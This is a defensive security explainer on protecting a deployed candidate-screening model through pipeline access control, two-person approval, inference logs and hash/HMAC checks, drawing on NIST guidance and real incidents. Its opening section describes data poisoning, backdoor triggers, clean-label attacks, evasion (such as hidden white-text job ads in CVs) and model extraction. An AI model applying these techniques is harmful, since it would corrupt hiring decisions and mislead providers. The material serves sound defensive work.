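# Cybersecurity controls for a deployed predictive model: pipeline access, file integrity, inference logs and the technical documentation

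## The parts of a deployed predictive model and how each can be attacked

A predictive model is a trained program that returns a score, a class or a forecast for each input. Banks use predictive models to rate borrowers, factories to forecast when a machine will fail, and mail services to filter spam. Generative models, which produce text and images, get more attention, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictive models still dominated the industrial use of AI in March 2025.

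Some attackers corrupt a model during training, some replace it afterwards, and others probe or copy it while it runs. Three groups of security controls address these attacks. The first limits who can change the training pipeline, the chain of data stores, code, jobs and machines that turns raw data into a trained model. The second uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered the model's files. The third keeps protected records of the predictions. No group works against every attacker, because a deployed model has several parts and different people can reach each one.

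The US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) to give the field one set of names for attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the harm the attacker wants. An integrity attack makes the model give predictions that suit the attacker. An availability attack keeps other users from getting timely and reliable answers. A privacy attack, in their usage, leaks either the training data or the model itself. Traditional security writing calls this a breach of confidentiality, which is a clearer term. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, so it does not cover the theft of an administrator password, even if the thief uses it to replace a model or wipe its records.

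### A model that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells a candidate-screening model to 2,000 employers, who together send it 50,000 applications a day. The model gives each application a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the applications in order of score, with those under 60 in a separate pile that few recruiters open. The trained model is a 200 MiB file, but the service also needs the code that turns a CV into numbers and the configuration that holds the threshold of 60. All of these are model artefacts, the files needed to reproduce the model's predictions. Employers report whom they interviewed and hired, and the company trains the next version on those reports.

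The company is invented, but its use of a model is ordinary. NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) uses almost the same example, a model that scans résumés, predicts success, and learns from later interviews and hires. As of 20 October 2026, the outline was still the project's latest text on predictive models, according to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

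The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider under the EU's AI Act as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The screening company is a provider, and would be one even if it supplied the model for free. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so each of the 2,000 employers is a deployer.

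The Act holds high-risk systems to stricter requirements. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, but one that scores and ranks candidates is, even when recruiters can override it, because the scores are a main input to their decision. The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV sets out what the documentation must contain, including the security measures.

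### Applications and labels

The pipeline starts with a store of past applications, which applicants wrote and employers forwarded. The provider's data engineers can edit them. Employers also label each application with the outcome the model should learn to predict, which is whether the applicant passed the interview and got the job. An applicant therefore controls the text of a training example but not its label. Employers set the label and, with a little effort, could also make up an applicant.

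Data poisoning means changing training data to change what the model learns. The crudest version is an availability attack, which makes the model worse for everyone, for example by randomly reporting good hires as bad ones. Vassilev and colleagues note that such label flipping may require changing a large percentage of the data. An average employer supplies 25 of 50,000 applications, or 0.05%, so one malicious employer would control too little data to succeed. Any damage would also show up as a drop in accuracy.

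Targeted poisoning, which causes wrong predictions for a few chosen cases or one group and leaves the rest alone, takes far fewer poisoned records than an attack on the whole model. To target a group, the attacker needs only a number of poisoned records proportional to the group's size, and little knowledge of the model. If an employer reports that every applicant from one small college failed the interview, and few other employers get applicants from that college, those reports could make up most of the model's training data on its graduates while hardly changing its average accuracy.

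In backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains the model to react to a hidden pattern, such as an odd phrase in the list of hobbies, and later puts the same pattern in an application that should get a high score. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. In hiring, an applicant has some control of both without breaking into anything, because a CV scored today becomes a training example next year. But the applicant doesn't control the label, so the planted CVs would have to belong to people who really got hired. Attacks under that restriction, known in the taxonomy as clean-label attacks, typically require more poisoned examples.

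Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. In the cases they document, however, the systems were learning continuously from what outsiders sent them, as the screening model does. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone fed VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified the family.

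### Training code, training and review

The next assets are the training code, the libraries it calls, and the machines that run it. The provider's engineers can change the code, automated jobs can start a training run, and the volunteers and companies who maintain the libraries can change what the code does without contacting the provider. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) liken training data to the outside components used in ordinary software, training code to the source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished product. Each is open to attacks equivalent to those on ordinary software, and some have already happened. Attackers have compromised components used by PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework. Others found ways to inject code through the automated systems that build and test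 such frameworks.

An attack on the code can leave the training data unchanged, so that even a full audit of the data would find nothing wrong. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. An attacker who controls which parts are switched off can lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes.

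Before release, a reviewer tests the new version on applications that the model has not seen. The assets at this stage are the test data and the approval. Testing usually catches availability poisoning, which tends to cause a large fall in standard performance measures, but it is likely to miss a backdoor because the test set almost certainly lacks the trigger. An attacker inside the company has the simpler options of editing the test set or approving a model they made themselves.

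### The registry and the model file

Approved versions go into a model registry, the store from which the live service fetches its model. Release engineers and deployment software can write to it, and its administrators have full control. Attacking the registry requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone could overwrite the 200 MiB model file with another of the same name, and 2,000 employers would start receiving scores from a model that nobody had reviewed. Raising the threshold from 60 to 75 in the configuration file would move thousands of people into the unread pile without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. These are attacks on integrity. A corrupted file that fails to load harms availability, and anyone who can read the registry can copy the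 model, which is a loss of confidentiality.

Replacing a model file can do more damage in some file formats. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file, so an attacker who replaces the model may also take over the machine that serves it.

Credentials are usually the weak spot. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the large public site for sharing models. A token stands in for a password, and whoever holds it can upload files in the owner's name. Some owners have access to hundreds of models. The screening company's registry is private, but a leaked token would work there too. The company can detect a swapped file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, with a trustworthy copy of the original hash.

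### The live service and its log

An inference call is a request to the running model together with the prediction it returns. Employers can make calls whenever they like. Applicants cannot make calls, but they write the text that the model receives, and they learn something from whether they get an invitation.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to get a wrong prediction. An attacker who doesn't know how the model works can try many variations and observe the results. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An average employer submits that many applications in 40 days, so an attacker with a customer account who spread the queries over the same period would not stand out by volume. A CV is harder to alter than a photograph, because text changes in whole words and must still read as a CV. But real attackers seldom use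 optimisation. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 deliberate evasions, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A job applicant could do the equivalent by pasting the job advertisement into the CV in white type.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. Researchers first extracted models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, from several online services. Later work showed that an exact copy is impossible and that a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general, but a thief needs only a copy that performs about as well. A rival could sell the copy, and an applicant's coach could use it to practise evading the original without the attempts appearing in the provider's log.

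Queries can also leak training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. For this model, a positive result would reveal to a current employer that the person had been looking for another job. Energy-latency attacks reduce availability by using inputs that tie up the model and slow it down for other users.

The last asset is the log, which records the score, time and model version for each call and grows by about 18 million entries a year. The service writes the log, and system administrators can usually delete entries from it. An intruder who replaced the model for a week has a reason to delete that week's entries. The provider might also have a reason to delete entries if a rejected applicant sues and the log shows a fault. NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for log deletion because it attacks the platform rather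 than the machine learning.

### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

The same attack calls for a different control depending on who attempts it. Limits on pipeline access keep outsiders, including applicants, customers and strangers, from breaking in. But most of what outsiders can do to this model involves submitting applications, outcome reports and inference calls, which the service is meant to accept. Access limits do not prevent this, and file checks do not detect it because the files do not change. The remaining control is to review the log, which may reveal a pattern.

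A compromised supplier doesn't need to log in to the provider's systems, because the provider installs the supplier's component itself. A digital signature proves who approved a file and that the file has not changed since, which protects against tampering by a third party in transit. But the signature will still be valid if the supplier approved a bad file, because it isn't evidence that the supplier is competent or honest.

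Insiders can attack a model using permissions they already hold. For a documented case of sabotage during training, Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. Narrow permissions and a second person's approval limit what any one employee can do. File checks help only if the insider cannot also replace the reference values, and logs help only if the insider cannot rewrite them. An outsider with a leaked token also counts as an insider for as long as the token works.

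NIST has begun to match controls to attack classes. Its outline links least privilege (giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs) to data poisoning and model poisoning, and real-time monitoring to model extraction. It lists file integrity, provenance and event logging only as proposed additions and does not yet assign attacks to them. The pairings below go further than NIST's. A "no" in the last column means that none of the three groups of controls prevents the attack, although one of them may reveal it.

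| Attack (NISTAML number, where one fits) | Harm | Most relevant control | Prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edits to training data or labels (.013, .023, .024) | Integrity, availability | Limits on pipeline access | Yes |
| Poison in genuine applications or outcome reports (.012, .021, .024) | Integrity, availability | Records that help trace the source | **No** |
| Malicious change to training code by one engineer (.023) | Integrity, availability | Limits on pipeline access, with a second approver | Yes, if the approver spots it |
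| Component already poisoned by its supplier (.051) | Integrity, availability | Signature, which identifies the supplier | **No** |
| Swapped or altered model file (.011, .026) | Integrity, availability | Hash and signature check before loading | Yes |
| Misleading application (.022, .025) | Integrity | Inference log | **No** |
| Extraction or membership inference through queries (.031, .033) | Confidentiality | Inference log | **No** |
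| Inputs that slow the service (.014) | Availability | Inference log | **No** |
| Erased or edited log entries | Integrity of the records | Tamper-evident log, which exposes the change | **No** |

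## Controlling who can change the training data, code and model

Every change to a training pipeline starts as a request from a person or program to a storage system or a machine. Access control has to establish who or what made the request (authentication), determine whether they are allowed to make the change (authorisation), and record the decision.

### How a change request is handled

Suppose a faulty import has marked 300 applicants as rejected when employers had hired them. A data engineer at the screening company wants to correct the labels.

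The engineer signs in to the company's identity service with a password and a physical security key. The service returns a token, a short signed statement of the engineer's name and role that expires in one hour. The engineer's software sends the label store a request to change 300 records, with the token attached. The store checks the token's signature and expiry time, then queries a policy service for a rule that allows the engineer to change those records. If there is no such rule, the store refuses the request. Refusing by default is safer because a forgotten rule then blocks legitimate work instead of allowing unauthorized access.

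The rule for label corrections requires a colleague's approval, so the data store holds each request until a second engineer agrees. It then makes the change and logs both names, the time, and the old and new values. It also logs refused requests, since a series of them may be the first sign of a stolen token.

The store itself has to block unauthorized changes. If the only check is in the web page that engineers normally use, anyone can bypass it by sending the request another way. A log entry is useful only if it identifies one person. If ten engineers share an account called "ml-admin", the log will show that ml-admin changed 300 labels, but not which engineer changed them.

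### Identities for programs

Programs make most of the requests in a pipeline, and a program can't tap a hardware security key to log in. Engineers have therefore often saved a password or access key for a training job in a configuration file, where anyone who copies it can use it for months.

A better method is for the platform that starts the job to give it a signed statement of which code the platform loaded and on which machine. The job exchanges this statement for a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a secret. The job can later use the same identity to sign the finished model.

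Credentials that expire sooner give a thief less time to use them. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, a key that engineers replace every 90 days keeps working for 45 days on average, while a one-hour token keeps working for 30 minutes, or 1/2,160 as long. The benefit is smaller in practice because an automated attack can do a lot in 30 minutes, and a thief who controls the machine can keep requesting new tokens.

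*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, recommends giving AI systems unique and traceable identities because an organization needs to know which system did what. The draft puts this recommendation in its highest priority class.

### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control, a company defines a role for each job function, attaches permissions to it, and assigns each person or program a role. These permissions are easy to read and check, but the method works poorly when permissions depend on circumstances. If the screening company started with five roles, kept four countries' data separate, and ran separate test, training and production environments, it could need 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 roles.

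In attribute-based access control, access rules check facts about the requester, the data and the time of the request. For example, a training job may read an application only if the job and the application belong to the same country and the job started from approved code. The company can keep its five roles and use attributes to narrow the access each role gives.

The drawback is that the attributes themselves then need protection, because anyone who can change the country tag on a set of applications can change who may read them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53, covers this problem in its controls on information flow. NIST advises organizations to consider whether such tags are accurate, whether anyone could change them without permission, and how firmly they are attached to the data.

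### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Least privilege limits what each identity can do, while separation of duties limits which permissions one person can combine. Permission to write training code and permission to approve models are each reasonable, but a person with both can release anything they like. SP 800-53 covers separation of duties under control AC-05, which NIST says helps "to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

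Under the control, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, a rule that small companies often break. Otherwise an administrator could grant themselves a permission, use it and erase the evidence. NIST also notes that conflicts can span several systems, so the screening company has to look at its data stores, code repository and registry together.

Independent review matters most when a model enters the model registry. The training job puts each candidate model in a holding area. Two reviewers, neither of whom wrote the new code or started the training run, examine the test results and approve or reject the model. A small release program copies the model into the approved area only if both reviewers approve it. Their approvals must refer to the exact files, or someone could swap the model after the review. They must also cover the configuration, including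 the threshold.

NIST calls this dual authorization and describes it under *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. Both people need the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

The risks to two reviewers' accounts aren't independent, because one phishing campaign could catch both reviewers. If the risks were independent and each account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, both would be stolen in only 0.04% of years. A busy second reviewer may also approve whatever the first one did, and the second approval helps only if that reviewer examines the change.

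### Isolated training and emergency access

A well-isolated training machine cannot connect to the open internet. It installs libraries from the company's own checked copies, reads one fixed snapshot of the data, and writes only to the registry's holding area. NIST calls isolated environments like this separate processing domains, and mentions virtual machines and physically separate hardware as ways to create them. A user can have broad permissions in one domain without having any outside it.

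Isolation is good at preventing theft because a malicious library on that machine would have nowhere to send the applications it read. The library could still alter the model, because it runs inside the training job, which has to be able to write a model.

Emergencies make all these rules harder to follow. For example, the service might start giving every applicant a score of zero at two in the morning, while both reviewers are asleep. Companies usually keep an emergency account for such cases. Using it alerts several people at once, the access expires after about an hour, and someone else reviews every action the next day.

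An emergency account that can load any model can be used to bypass the two-person rule at any time. It is safer to let the engineer on duty restore only a version that two people have already approved, which requires the company to keep such versions. Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. The company should also remove versions with known weaknesses from the list of those the engineer can restore, since an intruder might try to bring one back.

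### A permission matrix for the screening company

The table applies these rules to three kinds of employee and two programs. "Propose" means the change takes effect only after someone else approves it.

| Identity | Applications | Labels | Code | Registry | Production endpoint | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, edit | Read, propose corrections | Read, propose changes | None | None | None |
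| Training job | Read | Read | Read approved version | Add candidates | None | Add entries |
| Model reviewer | Read test set | Read test set | Read, approve | Read, give one of two approvals | None | Read training logs |
| Serving process | None | None | None | Read approved versions | Answer calls | Add entries |
| Auditor | None | None | Read | Read | None | Read |

The serving process can't access stored applications because it needs only the incoming application it is scoring. The auditor can't read applications either, since checking who changed a record seldom requires reading the application itself. No role in the table can delete log entries or write directly to the approved part of the registry.

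The first cell describes the weakest control. Data engineers can edit applications without a colleague's approval, because they fix thousands of formatting errors and having someone check each fix would stop the work. A dishonest engineer could use that permission to plant poisoned examples. The store can limit the damage by keeping every old version, so that the company can compare versions and restore an earlier one.

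The table omits the administrator of the policy service, who could grant themselves any permission in any column. The company should therefore require two people for changes to the rules, just as it does for a new model.

### What a thief could do with one credential

Suppose a thief copies a data engineer's credential from a laptop at a company where everyone works through a shared ml-admin account that has full permissions. In a single session, the thief could relabel past applicants, alter the training code, overwrite the model file, raise the threshold and delete the log of these changes. If the company took a week to notice, the altered model would have scored 350,000 applications. Investigators would have to use whatever records remained to work out which of the shared account's actions were the thief's.

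With the matrix in place, the same credential gives no access to the registry, the production endpoint or the logs. A colleague would have to review any label correction or code change, and might question it. The thief could still edit applications until the token expired, but the edits would have no effect until the next training run, and the company could undo them if it noticed in time.

The thief could also read the applications, which separation of duties does not prevent. A year's worth is about 18 million CVs. An attribute rule that limits engineers to the current week's batch would cut the number exposed to 350,000, or about 2%, but that would still be a serious privacy breach.

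Other credentials carry other risks:

- With the training job's credential, a thief could read all the training data and submit a candidate model. A backdoored candidate might well pass the reviewers' tests, so they also need evidence that it came from a genuine training run.
- A reviewer's credential supplies one approval out of two.
- With the serving process's credential, a thief could simply download the model, which is much quicker than extracting it through queries. If the thief controlled the serving machine itself, they could return any scores they liked while the correct model file sat untouched on the disk.
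- An auditor's credential exposes the logs, including applicants' scores, but changes nothing.

### NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI

Little of this is specific to machine learning. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes securing AI with SP 800-53 controls as similar to securing any other software. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, adding guidance and filling in values the catalogue leaves open.

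NIST's January 2026 outline of the predictive AI overlay has two use cases, recruitment and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a company analyses sensor data to forecast failures, issues work orders automatically and updates the model with the repairs that proved necessary. In both cases, the model can be hosted on the company's own machines or a third party's. The maintenance data is proprietary, so the company can decide, at least in principle, who may write to its training data, whereas a company screening job applicants must accept documents from the public.

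The outline assumes that an organization already has a working security programme and has applied NIST's moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. NIST says it may revise this assumption and has asked for alternatives.

STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, lists separation of duties in the moderate baseline. Dual authorization has no baseline mark in Open Security Architecture's copy, and the outline doesn't add it. A provider could therefore apply the moderate baseline and every control in the outline, and still let one person approve a model for release. The provider of a system that ranks 50,000 people a day should require a second approver without waiting for NIST to do so.

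Under NIST's least privilege control, AC-06, the organization should identify the minimum rights that "users, services, models, and pipelines" need for their tasks. It should consider giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring program its own identity, and it should restrict each service account to particular datasets, model artefacts and computing resources. These identities and resources are essentially the rows and columns of the matrix above. NIST also expects permissions to change over a model's life, so a training job should lose its access when training ends.

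NIST leaves the AC-06 requirement unchanged and only adds discussion, much of it about what organizations should "consider", so an auditor would find it hard to fail an organization on the added text.

Three related controls appear only in a list of proposed additions, with no guidance yet on predictive models:

- **AC-03, access enforcement.** Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a vendor's summary, describes this as enforcing approved authorisations in line with the organization's policy. In the example, it is the label store's refusal.
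- **CM-03, configuration change control.** This governs how an organization reviews, approves and records changes. Megas and colleagues cite it when they recommend version control for any change to hardware, software, configuration values or training data.
- **CM-05, access restrictions for change.** Only qualified and authorised people may start a change. Open Security Architecture's copy mentions automated workflows and fixed time windows for changes among the ways to enforce this.

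The full draft, which NIST will number IR 8605A, is late. NIST originally hoped to publish a draft of its first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the predictive AI draft to the quarter ending in June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's Security Engineering and Risk Management Group, expected the draft that summer and a final version by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In early December, NIST's project page still had only the outline.

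An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and on 20 October the project's name changed from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST did not change its earlier documents. A more substantial change may come from the next edition of the attack taxonomy, because the outline identifies attacks by the codes in the 2025 edition. NIST released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on AI agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

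The overlays will be voluntary even after NIST finishes them. For now, the outline is a useful checklist, but a provider shouldn't present it as a standard that its system meets.

### Four failures of access control

Public accounts of attacks on training platforms and build systems suggest which of these permissions matter most in practice.

**Ray clusters without a login.** Ray is open-source software that spreads machine learning work across many computers. Its interface for submitting jobs did not require a login, because the developers expected people to run it only inside a closed network. Many people put it on the internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for seven months, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, although the clusters also held models, datasets and passwords for other systems. In November 2025 Oligo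 described a second campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though the number of break-ins must be smaller.

Ray's developers disputed that this was a software flaw, since their instructions said to keep Ray on a private network. They had a point, but users fairly often don't read the instructions, and the system is unsafe when they don't. A login or closed network that let only the company's own scheduler start jobs would have stopped these attacks.

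Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker got a cryptocurrency miner into four of its releases. The Python Package Index, which distributes the library, traced the first two to the project's automated build system. That system had processed a stranger's proposed code change in a way that let the stranger influence the official release. The project removed those releases, but the attacker published two more with an old upload token that nobody had revoked.

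No permission boundary stopped the job that tests outsiders' proposals from affecting the job that builds releases, and there should have been one. Human approval before publication might have caught the first two releases, and deleting an unneeded token would have prevented the others. The screening company would have been exposed if it had installed new versions automatically.

**Training jobs on Vertex AI.** In November 2024 researchers at Palo Alto Networks disclosed two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. A person allowed to submit a custom training job could use it to reach stored data they had no permission to read, because the job ran under an identity with much wider access than theirs. Someone who deployed a malicious model could also copy other models in the same project. Google fixed both flaws.

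NIST SP 800-53 warns that when software runs with more privileges than the people who start it, those people may indirectly gain the extra privileges. A data engineer who could start training jobs of their own design would in effect have the permissions in the training job's row of the matrix as well as their own. Limiting the job's identity to one dataset and one output folder would have contained the first flaw, and giving each deployed model a separate identity would have contained the second.

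In January 2024 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described how they could have tampered with PyTorch. The project required approval before running code from first-time contributors, but not from anyone who had contributed before. The researchers became contributors by correcting a typo, and could then run their code on build machines that the project reused from one job to the next. This gave them access to credentials that could have let them upload altered releases, but they reported the problem instead.

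Requiring approval for every outside contribution would have stopped them, as would using disposable test machines that held no release credentials. NIST's catalogue also includes a stricter, optional rule that prohibits all privileged access by outsiders.

In all four cases, the weak point was a program that had too much access or accepted work from the wrong people. None began with a stolen employee password, but the sample is biased, because open-source projects and security researchers publish details that a company with a stolen password would usually keep quiet. Still, a provider that has carefully limited its employees' access but left its build system with full access probably has the harder half of the work left to do.

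### What the controls cost

Approvals will slow down research, the most common objection to them, if the company puts them in the wrong place. Suppose the team runs 200 experiments for every model it releases, and a review takes each reviewer half an hour. Having two people review every experiment would take 200 person-hours per release, compared with one person-hour if they reviewed only the released model.

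Reviewing the result and leaving experiments unrestricted also makes technical sense. Megas and colleagues write that it can be difficult or impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making and testing it. A reviewer reading ten altered lines of training code can spot an obvious trick, but can't tell what the model will learn. Engineers therefore need a place to try changes without waiting for approval, with copies of the data and no path to the registry except through review. When approvals take days, people start sharing accounts, which makes the log unreliable as a record of who did what.

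Permissions also accumulate when people change roles. A data engineer who becomes a model reviewer needs new permissions, but leaving the old ones in place inconveniences nobody. The same person can then edit the applications in the training data and approve the models trained on them, even though each permission was reasonable when granted. NIST recommends regularly reviewing privileges and removing those no longer needed, but managers tend to approve long lists without reading them. It works better to let permissions expire unless someone asks to renew them. The same rule is useful for programs, since a training job can otherwise keep its access after its project is abandoned.

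Misuse by insiders with legitimate access is the hardest kind to detect. NIST recommends logging the use of privileged functions as one way to detect it, but a dishonest change can look the same in the log as an honest one. An engineer who wanted to favour certain applicants would send the same kind of request as the engineer who corrected 300 labels after a faulty import, with a similar explanation, and a trusting colleague would approve it. To tell the two changes apart, the company has to compare the new labels with what the employers originally reported, so it should keep those reports in a store that its data engineers can read but not edit.

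## Checking model files with cryptographic hashes

Access controls reduce the number of people who can replace a model file, but they don't help the serving process detect a replacement. The process downloads the current model from the registry as 200 MiB of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they are the ones the reviewers approved. A cryptographic hash lets the service check this in under a second, no matter who changed the file or how they got in.

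### What a hash function does

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. The digest of the screening model is about 6.5 million times smaller than the model, so a vast number of other possible files must share it, and the method is secure only if nobody can find one.

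NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function should have:

- Preimage resistance means that, given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest.

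These definitions are informal. Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, give seven formal definitions for the same three ideas. Cryptographers measure the strength of each property in bits, where *n* bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ hash computations.

### Swapped files and dishonest authors

An outsider who wants to swap the screening model must produce a different file with the same digest as the existing one. Second-preimage resistance prevents this, though it is slightly weaker for long files. NIST gives SHA-256's second-preimage strength as 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. The 200 MiB model has 3,276,800 blocks, so L is about 21.6 and the strength is about 234 bits.

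A dishonest author has an easier task, because they can prepare two files with the same digest before anyone has computed it. They would submit a harmless model for review and later replace it with a backdoored one. Collision resistance protects against this, but it provides only half as many bits of security. N files form about N²/2 pairs, and any matching pair will do, so the author can expect a match after roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. They can create enough different files by altering the last digits of thousands of weights, which doesn't noticeably change a score. But at a billion billion hashes a second, 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about 11 trillion years.

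The difference matters with SHA-1, an older function that some tools still use. By NIST's formula, an outsider would still need about 138 bits of work to match an existing 200 MiB file. But collisions are easier to produce, and NIST warns that today's computers can create fraudulent messages with the same SHA-1 hash as the original. A company that used SHA-1 would therefore be fairly safe from outsiders, but not from its own engineers or a supplier who contributed part of the file. NIST (2022) recommends that federal agencies move as soon as possible to SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or to SHA-3.

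Preimage resistance is the hash property that matters least for detecting swapped files. It keeps someone who has only a digest from recovering the file, but it can't hide a very short file. If a file contains only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone with its digest can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The screening company shouldn't share that digest if it wants to keep the threshold secret.

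On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. Two days earlier, Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, had reported that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read a related US government warning as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. Those curves are used for digital signatures, not for hashing. Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which builds signatures out of hash functions, including SHA-256. That makes a serious break of SHA-256 unlikely, though it doesn't rule out every weakness. Recording the name of the hash function next to each digest is sensible because it lets the company change functions without redesigning the check.

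### The check, from training to loading

Let A be the approved file, A′ the file that the service later receives, and H the hash function. The check is:

d = H(A)

d′ = H(A′)

Reject A′ if d′ ≠ d.

A hash mismatch proves that the files differ but doesn't show by how much. The hash would change if someone altered the model to raise every score by 20 points, but also if they saved the same model again with a new timestamp in the file.

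The formula is simple, and most mistakes are in when and where the company applies it. For the screening model, the procedure has four steps:

1. The training job computes the digest as soon as it has saved the model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the reason in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025): a malicious insider could tamper with the model between training and publication. A digest computed after that would match the altered file.
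2. The job sends the digest to a store that the registry's administrators can't change. The reviewers approve that digest, and the release program then marks it as current.
3. The serving process fetches the file, computes its digest again and compares the two before loading anything. Some file formats run code on loading, so a later check could come too late.
4. If the digests differ, the process refuses to serve the model and alerts an engineer. It can return to the previous approved version, which has to pass the same check.

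CoSAI advises checking a model immediately after download and ideally again just before loading it, because someone could change it in between. If the program hashes the file and then reopens it to load it, the file could still change in the short time between those steps. It is safer to read the file into memory once, then hash and load those same bytes.

If the service refuses to start when the model file's hash doesn't match, anyone who can damage the file can stop the service from restarting, and so can a failing disk. Refusal is still the better default for a hiring model, because an hour without scores only delays about 2,000 applications, while an hour of wrong scores could deny some of those applicants an interview without anyone noticing. A company whose model shuts down overheating machines might reasonably want a simple backup rule to take over instead.

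### Why a digest needs its own protection

Many projects publish a digest in a file beside the model. This catches incomplete downloads and disk errors, but it offers little protection against an intruder. Someone who can overwrite the model can also replace the digest with one computed from the new file.

The usual remedy, when the digest has to travel with the model, is a keyed code called an HMAC. The company and the serving process share a secret key K. If M is the record that contains the digest, the company computes

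HMAC_K(M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

and stores the result with M. Here ‖ means joining two pieces of data, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. The serving process repeats the calculation and rejects the record if the result differs. The two layers are there for a reason. With SHA-256, a person who saw the simpler code H(K ‖ M) could continue the calculation and produce a valid code for a longer record without knowing K.

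Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested what plain digests and HMACs can and can't detect. Modelstamp is a Python library that saves a model with a record of its digest, size and software environment, and checks these before loading the model. The experiment changed the files in eight ways:

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model, original record | Rejected | The digests differ |
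| Original model, altered digest | Rejected | The digests differ |
| New model with a new record, no HMAC required | **Accepted** | The new pair is consistent |
| Altered description of the model, no HMAC required | **Accepted** | The model's digest doesn't cover the description |
| Pair with an HMAC replaced by a pair without one | Rejected | The verifier requires an HMAC |
| New pair with an HMAC from an untrusted key | Rejected | The code is invalid |
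| New pair with an HMAC from the shared key | **Accepted** | Anyone with the key can make a valid code |
| Older valid pair put back | **Accepted** | The code is still valid |

All eight results matched the predictions. The tool accepted four of the eight changes, but that doesn't mean it misses half of real attacks, because Dhekne designed both the tool and the tests and chose some of the changes expecting them to succeed. The results are more useful for listing what a company needs besides the tool.

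The shared key is a particular problem for a service that runs on many machines, because each machine needs the key to check an HMAC and can also use it to create one. If the screening company used 20 machines, an intruder on any of them could make a malicious model that the other 19 would accept. The company also couldn't prove to an outsider which key holder had approved a file. A digital signature avoids both problems because the key that checks a signature can't create one.

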